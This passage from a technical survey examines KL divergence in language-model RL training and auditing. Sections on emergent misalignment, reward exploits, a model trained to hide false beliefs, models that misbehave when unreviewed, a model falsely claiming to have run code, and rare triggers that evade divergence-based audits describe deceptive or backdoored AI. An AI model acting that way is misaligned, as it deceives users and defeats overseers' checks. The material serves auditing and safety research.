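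For agents, the best-documented case is the recipe in *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, including Lambert, 2026) for training models to work in a computer terminal. The recipe bases the reward on tests of the agent's work and sets β, the weight of the KL penalty, to zero. It raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of long terminal tasks, from 21% to 33%. But training was unstable, and runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the reward overall.

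Ivison and colleagues give no figures for this trade-off. The way they chose their final models also favoured dropping the penalty. They tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best one, so a collapse late in a run wasted computing time but didn't harm the model they released. A developer who wants to keep training for thousands of steps has more reason to accept a lower reward in exchange for stability.

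*Terminal-RSI* (2026), another recipe for terminal agents, also uses PPO without a penalty. It notes that the tilting formula describes the penalized objective, not the one used in its training. Without the penalty, there is no unique optimum to compare a run's KL with, so a final value of 5 or 50 nats can't show whether training has gone far enough.

### Drift from the sampler

Without the penalty, training can move the policy far from the reference model, but each update still has to be reliable. Researchers have therefore shifted their attention to the sampler, the copy of the policy that generated the training responses.

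Policy-gradient methods treat responses as if the current policy had generated them, which is rarely quite true in large-scale agent training. Some tasks take much longer than others, so developers run generation and training at the same time instead of waiting for the slowest agent. As a result, the policy may have changed several times before a response reaches the trainer. Ivison and colleagues allowed a lag of up to four steps. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report, describes asynchronous algorithms of this kind for learning from long interactions.

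The sampler and the trainer can also give slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their parameters are identical, because they usually run on different software that rounds numbers differently. For Qwen 3.5, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision greatly reduced the largest of these differences.

Small differences matter more in long tasks. If the two log-probabilities differ by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats at each token, the errors over a 100-token answer add up to about 0.1 nats. Over 65,536 tokens, the maximum length in the terminal recipe, they add up to about 2.6 nats, enough to make the ratio of the two probabilities wrong by a factor of 13. This fits Ivison and colleagues' observation that instability increased after 10 turns of interaction and didn't appear in pilot experiments with fewer than five.

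PPO and GRPO limit the effect of differences between the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities by clipping their ratio for each token, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. For rare tokens, this ratio is a poor measure of how much the distribution has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, although the distribution has hardly changed. If a common token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, which is within the clipping range, although 15% of the total probability has moved to other tokens.

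The terminal recipe therefore uses DPPO, a variant that ignores a token when the difference between its two probabilities exceeds 0.1. This rule can drop the second token but keeps the first. In the recipe's experiments, collapse was less severe with DPPO than with GRPO. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use similar rules to discard tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two models.

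These rules keep each update close to the policy that produced its data, but unlike a penalty toward the starting model, they don't limit how far the policy can move over many updates.

### Small penalties and moving references

Other developers have found the penalty necessary. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, used GRPO to teach small vision-language models to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos. Without a penalty, training easily collapsed, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. Their 2-billion-parameter model went from 23.3% to 35.4% on a spatial reasoning benchmark. Their evidence for the penalty is one pair of curves showing how well the model kept to the required answer format, and they suggest that the effect may be specific to this kind of task.

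*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes much longer training with the same β. The company trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following. The report argues that dropping the penalty makes more sense for base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning and need to change a lot. NVIDIA's starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, so staying near it had some value.

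It is surprising that a β of 0.0001 has any effect, because with rewards between 0 and 1 it would let the optimal policy make a response up to e^10,000 times as likely as before, which is effectively no limit. The k3 estimator may explain the effect, since both groups put it in the loss. Liu and colleagues' comparison showed that k3 strongly raises the probability of a sampled token that has become much less likely. If the token is 10,000 times less likely than under the reference model, k3's coefficient is about −10,000. Multiplying by β gives −1, which is about as large as a typical reward signal in GRPO, where rewards are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. For a token that has become 10,000 times more likely, the product is only 0.0001. If this explanation is right, the penalty would do almost nothing until training had nearly eliminated something the reference model used to write.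 Neither group tested this explanation.

#### Resetting the reference

NVIDIA also found that a fixed reference eventually hindered training. As the policy moved away from the reference, the KL term took up more of the loss and the updates shrank. NVIDIA therefore replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. After eight consecutive runs with several resets, scores had risen by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp decline. But NVIDIA also changed the data, the reward and the number of responses per problem between runs, so the gains can't be credited to the resets alone.

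Ackermann and colleagues, who found that resets outperformed fixed penalties on summarization, also made a cleaner comparison. They kept the original reference but lowered the penalty during training, dividing β by 2 in the second period, by 3 in the third, and so on. In every period, this has the same optimum as resetting the reference. The decaying penalty beat a fixed one, but resets reached a higher gold reward than either.

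That result comes from one 1-billion-parameter model and a learned reward. In the paper's experiment with general instructions, resets brought no consistent gain over an ordinary penalty. With resets, the win rate was 0.5 points higher for the smallest model, but 0.5 points lower for the middle one and 3.6 points lower for the largest. Resets seem to be a reasonable way to continue a stalled run, but they aren't clearly better than an ordinary penalty in general.

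#### What resets do to the budget

A KL penalty no longer limits total divergence from the original model when the reference moves during training. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses the ideal case, in which each round reaches its optimum and the next round uses that optimum as its starting point and reference. The table shows this process for a problem that the original model solves 1% of the time, with β = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

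| Round | Success rate | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.095 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 0.022 | 4.3 |

With a fixed reference, this penalty would have held the success rate at 2.7%. Resetting the reference each round lets it reach 97%, although the logged divergence never exceeds 0.13 nats in a round and totals 0.48 over the eight rounds. The divergence from the original model is nine times that total. The logged value is also a poor guide to progress, because it is small both in the first round, when correct answers are too rare for the model to change much, and in the eighth, when little remains to learn.

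Resetting the reference model to the current policy during training weakens any safety argument based on a KL cap. Under a single budget of 2 nats, an event with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most 18%. Under two budgets of 1 nat with a reset between them, it can rise to 9.5% in the first round and 68% in the second. Only a comparison with the original checkpoint shows how far the policy has moved in total.

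### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment makes it harder to treat divergence as a sign of progress, because the model learns the behavior in its training data but also becomes harmful in other ways. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

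When a model is fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, its answers to unrelated questions tend to become more harmful as it learns the task, so a falling loss or rising divergence can be a misleading sign of progress. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on such data, including risky financial advice. In most cases, answers to unrelated questions became more harmful as the loss on the narrow data fell. They also trained one model with a range of learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no meaningful difference between schedules.

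Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents broad misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers in four fields and added a penalty to the usual SFT loss, equal to 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model. They computed this KL only on the training examples, not on the unrelated questions used to test for broad misalignment. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it was harmful but coherent.

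The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the unrelated questions and to new questions from the training field. On the unrelated questions, 0.08% of the original model's answers were misaligned.

| Training data | Unrelated, no defence | Unrelated, KL penalty | Same field, no defence | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
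| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed 90% to 92% of the broad misalignment in each field, and 31% to 62% of the narrow behaviour. It also made the answers more coherent. So a penalty on the training examples also limited changes outside them, as we would expect from the forgetting law. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern was the same in all four fields and similar in a 32-billion-parameter model.

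In this experiment, the narrow behaviour stands for whatever a customer wants the model to learn, so suppressing it counts against a defence even when the behaviour itself is undesirable. Kaczér and colleagues also tested a defence that mixed in 5% of ordinary instruction data, choosing examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than the original model did and leaving out refusals. Broad misalignment fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, while the narrow behaviour stayed about as common as without any defence. The model could therefore learn the task without the broad change. The KL penalty reduced both because it doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones.

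Soligo and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Kaczér and colleagues, offer the explanation that becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change in a model's parameters than becoming harmful in only one field, and that the result is more stable. Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that a little further training without the penalty lets the harm spread. A model with low divergence can therefore be close to a much worse one.

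#### Harmless tasks far from the reference

Kaczér and colleagues tested how much the penalty hurts performance on harmless tasks. They made up algebra problems with swapped operators, where a plus sign might mean division, and used reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. They also trained a smaller model on GSM8K with GRPO. The table gives accuracy on these tasks.

| Task | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
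|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algebra | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Swapped operators, level 1 | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Swapped operators, level 2 | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.0% |
| Swapped operators, level 3 | 0% | 37.7% | 0% |
| Faroese questions | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| GSM8K, with GRPO | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

With the penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped operators. The penalty appears to have prevented learning, but its stated strength doesn't explain this. Suppose an answer depends on one token that the original model gives a probability of 0.1%. Minimizing the SFT loss plus 0.1 times the reverse KL would raise that probability to 97%, or to 91% with forward KL. The penalty may have stalled learning early in training, before the model had worked out the new rules. Or the code may have scaled the two terms differently, for example by summing the KL over tokens while averaging the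 loss.

The Faroese result shows that a low initial score doesn't by itself mean a task is far from the reference model. The original model got none of these questions right, yet it learned them slightly better with the penalty than without. The score counted only exact matches, so a model that found the right passage but answered in a full sentence would have scored zero. Learning to give short answers takes much less divergence than learning a new meaning for the plus sign. Kaczér and colleagues consider it an open question how often the penalty would hinder real tasks.

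### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably (sharpening). Ivison and colleagues conclude that their terminal agent gained new capabilities, because its scores also rose on tasks outside its training, for example from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics. By the event inequality, a KL divergence of 0.10 nats per response would be enough for the mathematics gain if it were spread evenly over the problems, and sharpening could easily produce that much. The minimum would be much higher if the gain came from problems that the original model almost never solved.

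Tilting only reweights texts that the reference model could already produce, but a language model gives almost every text some probability, including correct solutions that nobody would ever see it write. The theory of the penalized optimum therefore supports sharpening less than it seems to.

If a solution has ten steps and the reference model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will write the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the policy succeeds 35% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 18 nats. The divergence is the same whether we call this sharpening, because the reference model could already produce every step, or a new ability, because the reference model would never have solved the problem in practice.

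Training could hardly find such a solution by sampling it directly. Methods like GRPO provide no learning signal on a problem when every attempt fails, which happened on roughly 40% of the terminal agent's training tasks, with 32 attempts at each. The policy would first have to learn the individual steps on easier problems, until it could sometimes solve the harder ones. A fixed KL penalty can interrupt this process because it penalizes the total divergence from the original model, even when each new change to the policy is small. This is the best argument for resets and for dropping the penalty, though none of these experiments tested it directly.

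A small divergence can show that the reference model already had an ability. If a policy always solves a problem and its reverse KL on that problem is K nats, the reference model must solve it with a probability of at least e^−K. At 3 nats, this minimum is about 5%, so the ability was already there. At 30 nats, it is about one in ten trillion, which is too low to be informative. Such a large total isn't evidence of a new ability either, because changes of style alone can produce it over a long chain of reasoning. Sampling the reference model many times is then a better test, but a thousand failures in a row show only that its success rate is probably below 0.3%, and raising a success rate of 0.3% to 100% can take as little as 5.8 nats.

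## Divergence as an auditing quantity

An auditor checks a model for changes that its users, or even its developer, don't know about. The auditor may compare a fine-tuned model with its reference model and ask whether it has changed, what has changed, and whether the change is dangerous. KL divergence suits the first question because it is zero only when the two models' distributions are identical. It is much less useful for the other two because it is an average over responses, which discards the information about which ones became more likely.

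### Equal divergence, different changes

Suppose that 1% of a reference model's responses have some feature, and that fine-tuning gives every response that feature. The feature is a stock opening phrase in one fine-tuned model, a correct method of solving the problem in another, and an exploit that earns a high reward for a wrong answer in a third. By the event inequality, each change requires a KL divergence of at least ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and exactly ln 100 if training changes nothing else. Reversing the direction of the divergence doesn't distinguish the three models either. If each feature reaches 99% instead of 100%, the minimum is about 4.5 nats for both forward and reverse KL.

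A fourth model matches the reference exactly on all but one prompt in a million. On that prompt, the trigger, it always gives a harmful response that the reference model would give about once in 500 million attempts. The divergence is 20 nats on that prompt and 0.00002 nats averaged over all prompts.

| What fine-tuning made certain | Average KL (nats) | Training reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
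| Stock phrase | 4.6 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Correct method | 4.6 | Higher | More |
| Reward exploit | 4.6 | Higher | Fewer |
| Harm on a rare trigger | 0.00002 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The training reward separates the stock phrase from the method and the exploit, and an independent check of the answers separates the method from the exploit. Neither reveals the trigger unless the test prompts include it. A random sample of 100,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including it. Even then, the sample's average KL would be only 0.0002 nats, although the largest KL for a single prompt would be 20 nats. The auditor needs about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger.

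In practice, two models with nearly the same divergence from the original can differ widely in accuracy. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares two ways of pruning (setting some weights to zero) a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. On school mathematics problems, both pruned models had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats per token from the original, but one had lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other had gained 4.8.

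### Testing whether a model has changed

If an auditor can compute both models' probabilities, the KL is the average rate at which evidence of a difference accumulates. At 4.6 nats per response, two responses typically move even odds to about 10,000 to 1. At the 0.094 nats of the medicine example, reaching the same odds takes about 100 responses. For the rare trigger, this calculation gives 460,000 responses, which is too low because the evidence comes 20 nats at a time and the auditor has to wait a million prompts on average for it.

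People who use a model through a commercial API usually see only text. The provider may have compressed the model, fine-tuned it or replaced it with a cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test for such changes by statistically comparing a sample of responses from the API with a sample from a trusted copy of the model. They measure the similarity of two responses by counting the positions where both have the same token. If responses from the same source are more alike, on average, than responses from different sources, the two distributions differ.

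With about 10 responses to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of change. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

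The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles. An auditor may therefore not need to know what a model was fine-tuned on to detect that it was fine-tuned. But a positive result doesn't show what changed. The similarity measure depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it could also miss a change in how tokens are combined.

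Later tests need fewer responses per prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses one API response per prompt and ranks it among responses that the auditor generates with the reference model, which the API claims to serve. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each API response by its probability under the reference model, without generating comparison responses. It then adjusts for how randomly the API samples and counts the unusually improbable responses. This uses only one of the two probabilities in KL's log-ratio, since the auditor knows the reference model's probabilities but not the served model's.

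A provider might also substitute another model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many requests an auditor needs to catch this with probability 1 − δ:

requests = ln(1/δ) / (εq),

where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q is the share of its responses that reveal the switch. If ε is 10% and q is 30%, a 95% chance of detection takes 100 requests. The same formula gives the 3 million prompts for the rare trigger, with ε at one in a million and q at 1. In the paper's experiments, q for a model served at reduced numerical precision depended heavily on the test prompts and the model.

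#### The noise floor

Numerical differences like those between a sampler and a trainer with identical weights also limit how small a change an auditor can detect. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, ran a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in two standard ways, once processing a whole text together and once token by token with stored intermediate results. The KL between the two runs was 0.000018 nats per token in FP16, a common 16-bit number format, and 0.0011 in BF16, a less precise one. Over a 100-token response, that is 0.0018 nats in FP16 and 0.11 in BF16. The rare trigger's average of 0.00002 nats is about 90 times smaller than 0.0018, so numerical noise would hide it if an auditor ran the two models on different software.

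The software that calculates KL also adds errors. For the FP16 comparison, PyTorch's standard function returned a negative value nearly six times as large as the true KL. Programmers often replace negative values with zero, which hides the error. When Yang and colleagues compared a model with a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight, one setting of the function returned exactly zero, and an auditor relying on it would have concluded that the models were identical. These errors arise because the KL of two similar distributions is a tiny difference between much larger numbers. Calculating KL directly from the logits, the scores that a network produces before converting them to probabilities, reduced the error to less than 0.05% in the comparison of the two runs.

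### Measuring damage from compression

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, often by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They want the compressed model to behave like the original, so they often report the KL between the two, usually as forward KL per token. Many compressed versions of the same model exist, which makes compression a good test of what a small KL implies.

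KL can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra et al., 2024) found that six quantization methods changed accuracy by at most about 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or the reverse. The gains and losses nearly cancelled because wrong answers were more likely to change. Compressing a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its correct answers on a broad knowledge test and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. On this test, the rank correlation between KL and the number of switches was 0.98.

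But a switch can be an improvement or a loss. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express this as an identity:

change in score = (switches / questions) × (2f − 1),

where f is the share of switches from wrong to right. If 100 of 1,000 answers switch, the score rises by 2 percentage points when f is 60% and falls by 2 when f is 40%. KL can help estimate the number of switches, but it contains no direct information about f.

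They tested 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another. Across all versions, the rank correlation between KL and average benchmark score was −0.72 for the first model and −0.86 for the second. Among versions close to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. KL still correlated with the number of switches in this range, at 0.94 and 0.55. Replacing the average KL with its median or 99th percentile made no real difference.

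They chose the cutoff for "close to the original" partly so that the correlation would not be significant, which makes the result look circular. But they found almost the same thing when they selected the versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score. Each group has only about 20 versions with similar scores, so a weak relationship could still exist. A test on individual coding problems supports their conclusion. When exactly one of two compressed models solved a problem, it was the one with the lower KL on that problem only 42% to 49% of the time.

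*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding noise to six models left their accuracy intact as long as the KL stayed below 0.01 nats. Above that, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the KL. The threshold is not a safe limit for fine-tuning, because training on a faulty reward may push the model toward an exploit, which random noise is unlikely to do. If the figure is a per-token average, as is usual in compression research, it allows 10 nats over a 1,000-token response, more than twice the KL needed to make the reward exploit certain.

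#### Total variation as a companion

Comparing KLs from different reports is also risky. Felicio measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models and counted how often the most likely next token changed. For two copies of the same model tested on the same text, the one with the lower KL had fewer changes in all but 0.2% of pairs. For pairs from different models and texts, the exceptions rose to 10.8%.

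Total variation distance, averaged over tokens, gave the wrong order in only 1.3% of those pairs. It was also easy to interpret, because the share of changed tokens was typically about 1.05 times the total variation. KL doesn't convert to changed tokens as simply. When compression shifts the logits slightly, total variation grows in proportion to the shift but KL grows with its square, so cutting the KL to a quarter only halves the number of changed tokens. The conversion from KL also depends on how evenly the divergence is spread over the text.

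Felicio warns that these results may not carry over to fine-tuning. Compression shifted the logits in much the same way as random noise, whereas fine-tuning pushes them in chosen directions.

### Inferring the training prompts

An auditor may also want to know which prompts a developer used for training, for example when the owner of a private test suspects that the developer trained on it. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses KL for this purpose. Methods for detecting training data usually look for text the model predicts suspiciously well, but reinforcement learning has no fixed text to look for because the model writes its own responses.

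They instead compared the model before and after training. For each mathematics prompt, they sampled several responses from each version and measured its success rate. They also used k3 to estimate the KL per token on the fine-tuned model's responses, and calculated two related measures of how much more likely those responses had become. They then trained a classifier on prompts of known status to combine these measures.

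For Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the classifier ranked a random training prompt above a random unseen one 71% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a threshold strict enough to wrongly flag only one unseen prompt in 1,000, it identified 7% to 15% of the training prompts, compared with less than 2% for the best older method. Divergence was the most useful single measure at this threshold, while the success rate after training was better for ranking prompts overall.

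The method works mainly when training has changed the model's behaviour on a prompt. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the ranking was right 94% of the time for prompts on which the model was still learning, but no better than chance for those it had already mastered. High divergence alone isn't a reliable sign of training. In one of the four models, the training prompts that the classifier identified most confidently had unusually low divergence. Detection was near chance early in training, and a full run passed over the same prompts 60 times, so training with less repetition would probably leave a weaker trace.

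### Finding what changed

To find out what a model has learned, an auditor has to look at the log-ratios before averaging them. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) does this with ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. At each position, the method subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and selects the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token is selected and lists the most frequent ones.

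At each position, a token's difference in logits equals its log-ratio plus a constant that is the same for every token. Diff Mining therefore ranks tokens by the same log-ratios that KL averages, but it doesn't weight them by probability. For example, if a rare token's probability rises from one in 100 million to one in a million, its log-ratio is 4.6, but it adds only 0.000005 nats to the reverse KL at that position. A token that rises this much at thousands of positions would be near the top of the list while barely affecting the KL.

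The main demonstration uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The list of tokens pointed to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" was near the top, and the model had been trained to believe that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. "Kotlin", a programming language, was also high on the list, but the name alone doesn't reveal that the belief concerned how Kotlin code handles missing values. The tokens help an auditor decide what to investigate, but the auditor still has to question the model to learn what it does with them.

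A list built on general web text can miss a change that appears only in some contexts. Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about responses in Spanish, and mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

Kocher and colleagues also compared their method, Diff Mining, with one that examines a model's internal activations. Developers can obscure a fine-tuning topic by mixing in unrelated text, so the comparison covered mixtures with up to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every mixture, and an AI agent given its list guessed the topic better. Language models judged the relevance of the tokens and the quality of the guesses, and the experiments covered a limited range of models, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction.

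Log-ratios can also show where in a response the change occurs. Felicio measures concentration as the average of √KL over tokens divided by the square root of the average KL. This ratio is 1 when every token has the same divergence, and √s when the divergence is spread equally over a share s of the tokens and is zero on the rest. The typical value was 0.38 for mathematics solutions, as if 14% of the tokens carried all the divergence, and 0.75 for ordinary text, as if 56% did. These figures are for compressed models, and fine-tuning could concentrate the change more or less.

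#### Behaviour behind a trigger

A hidden behaviour that depends on a trigger may not show in responses to ordinary prompts. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the response. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. They also trained five matching models that always behaved well. Ten standard techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour produced misbehaviour at indistinguishable rates in the two groups.

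They then fine-tuned each model on open examples of the suspected behaviour, updating only a small random share of the trainable parameters. With 5% of the parameters updated, every model with a hidden behaviour learned to show it openly more than its counterpart did. Updating too few parameters taught the models nothing, and updating too many removed the difference.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes pretends to have run code, but earlier researchers needed a large search to find prompts that triggered this. With 5% of the parameters, the model pretended 64% as much as it did with all of them. The figure was zero for two behaviours that the same search had failed to find.

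Kane and colleagues' method requires the auditor to guess the behaviour but not the trigger, and guessing the trigger is the hardest part of the thought experiment. They didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit. Two models can evidently look the same on ordinary prompts and still differ in how easily further training brings out harmful behaviour, so a low KL on those prompts can't rule out such a difference.

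### Choosing what to measure and report

An auditor should measure divergence on prompts that resemble the model's real use, and separately on sets chosen for particular risks, such as dangerous requests, tasks whose reward the model could exploit, and tests of skills it might have forgotten. A single average over all prompts can hide a large change in one of these sets. Reverse KL is useful for finding new behaviour, and forward KL for finding behaviour that has disappeared, such as a warning the model used to give.

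The total KL divergence per response is the right measure for claims about how much more likely an event could have become. To find where in the response the model changed, the auditor needs the divergence at each token. If fine-tuning raises one token's probability from 1% to 100% in a 1,000-token response, the divergence at that token is 4.6 nats, but the average per token rises by less than 0.005 nats.

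The average divergence should be reported with the highest values and the responses that produced them. Someone has to read those responses, because a harmless new format can cause as much divergence as an exploit. Sorting by divergence works best when the fine-tuned model is otherwise close to its reference. After long training on reasoning, an ordinary response may diverge from the reference by far more than 20 nats, and the trigger would no longer stand out.

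The highest KL divergence in a sample of prompts may be lower than the highest over all prompts. If an auditor checks 100,000 random prompts and finds no harmful responses, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. For a service that answers 10 million prompts a day, that would be up to 300 harmful responses daily.

A reported divergence is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know the reference checkpoint, the sampling settings and the estimator. The reference should be the original model, not one that the developer reset during training. The auditor should also report the KL between two runs of the reference model, to show how much of the result could be numerical noise.

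Whether the change is dangerous depends on the effects of the new responses, and a small KL doesn't show that these are harmless, as we saw from the bounds on rare events. The report therefore needs task scores from before and after fine-tuning, a check of the answers that is independent of the training reward, and a direct search for harmful behaviour. If these tests find harm, a low divergence is no reason to discount it.
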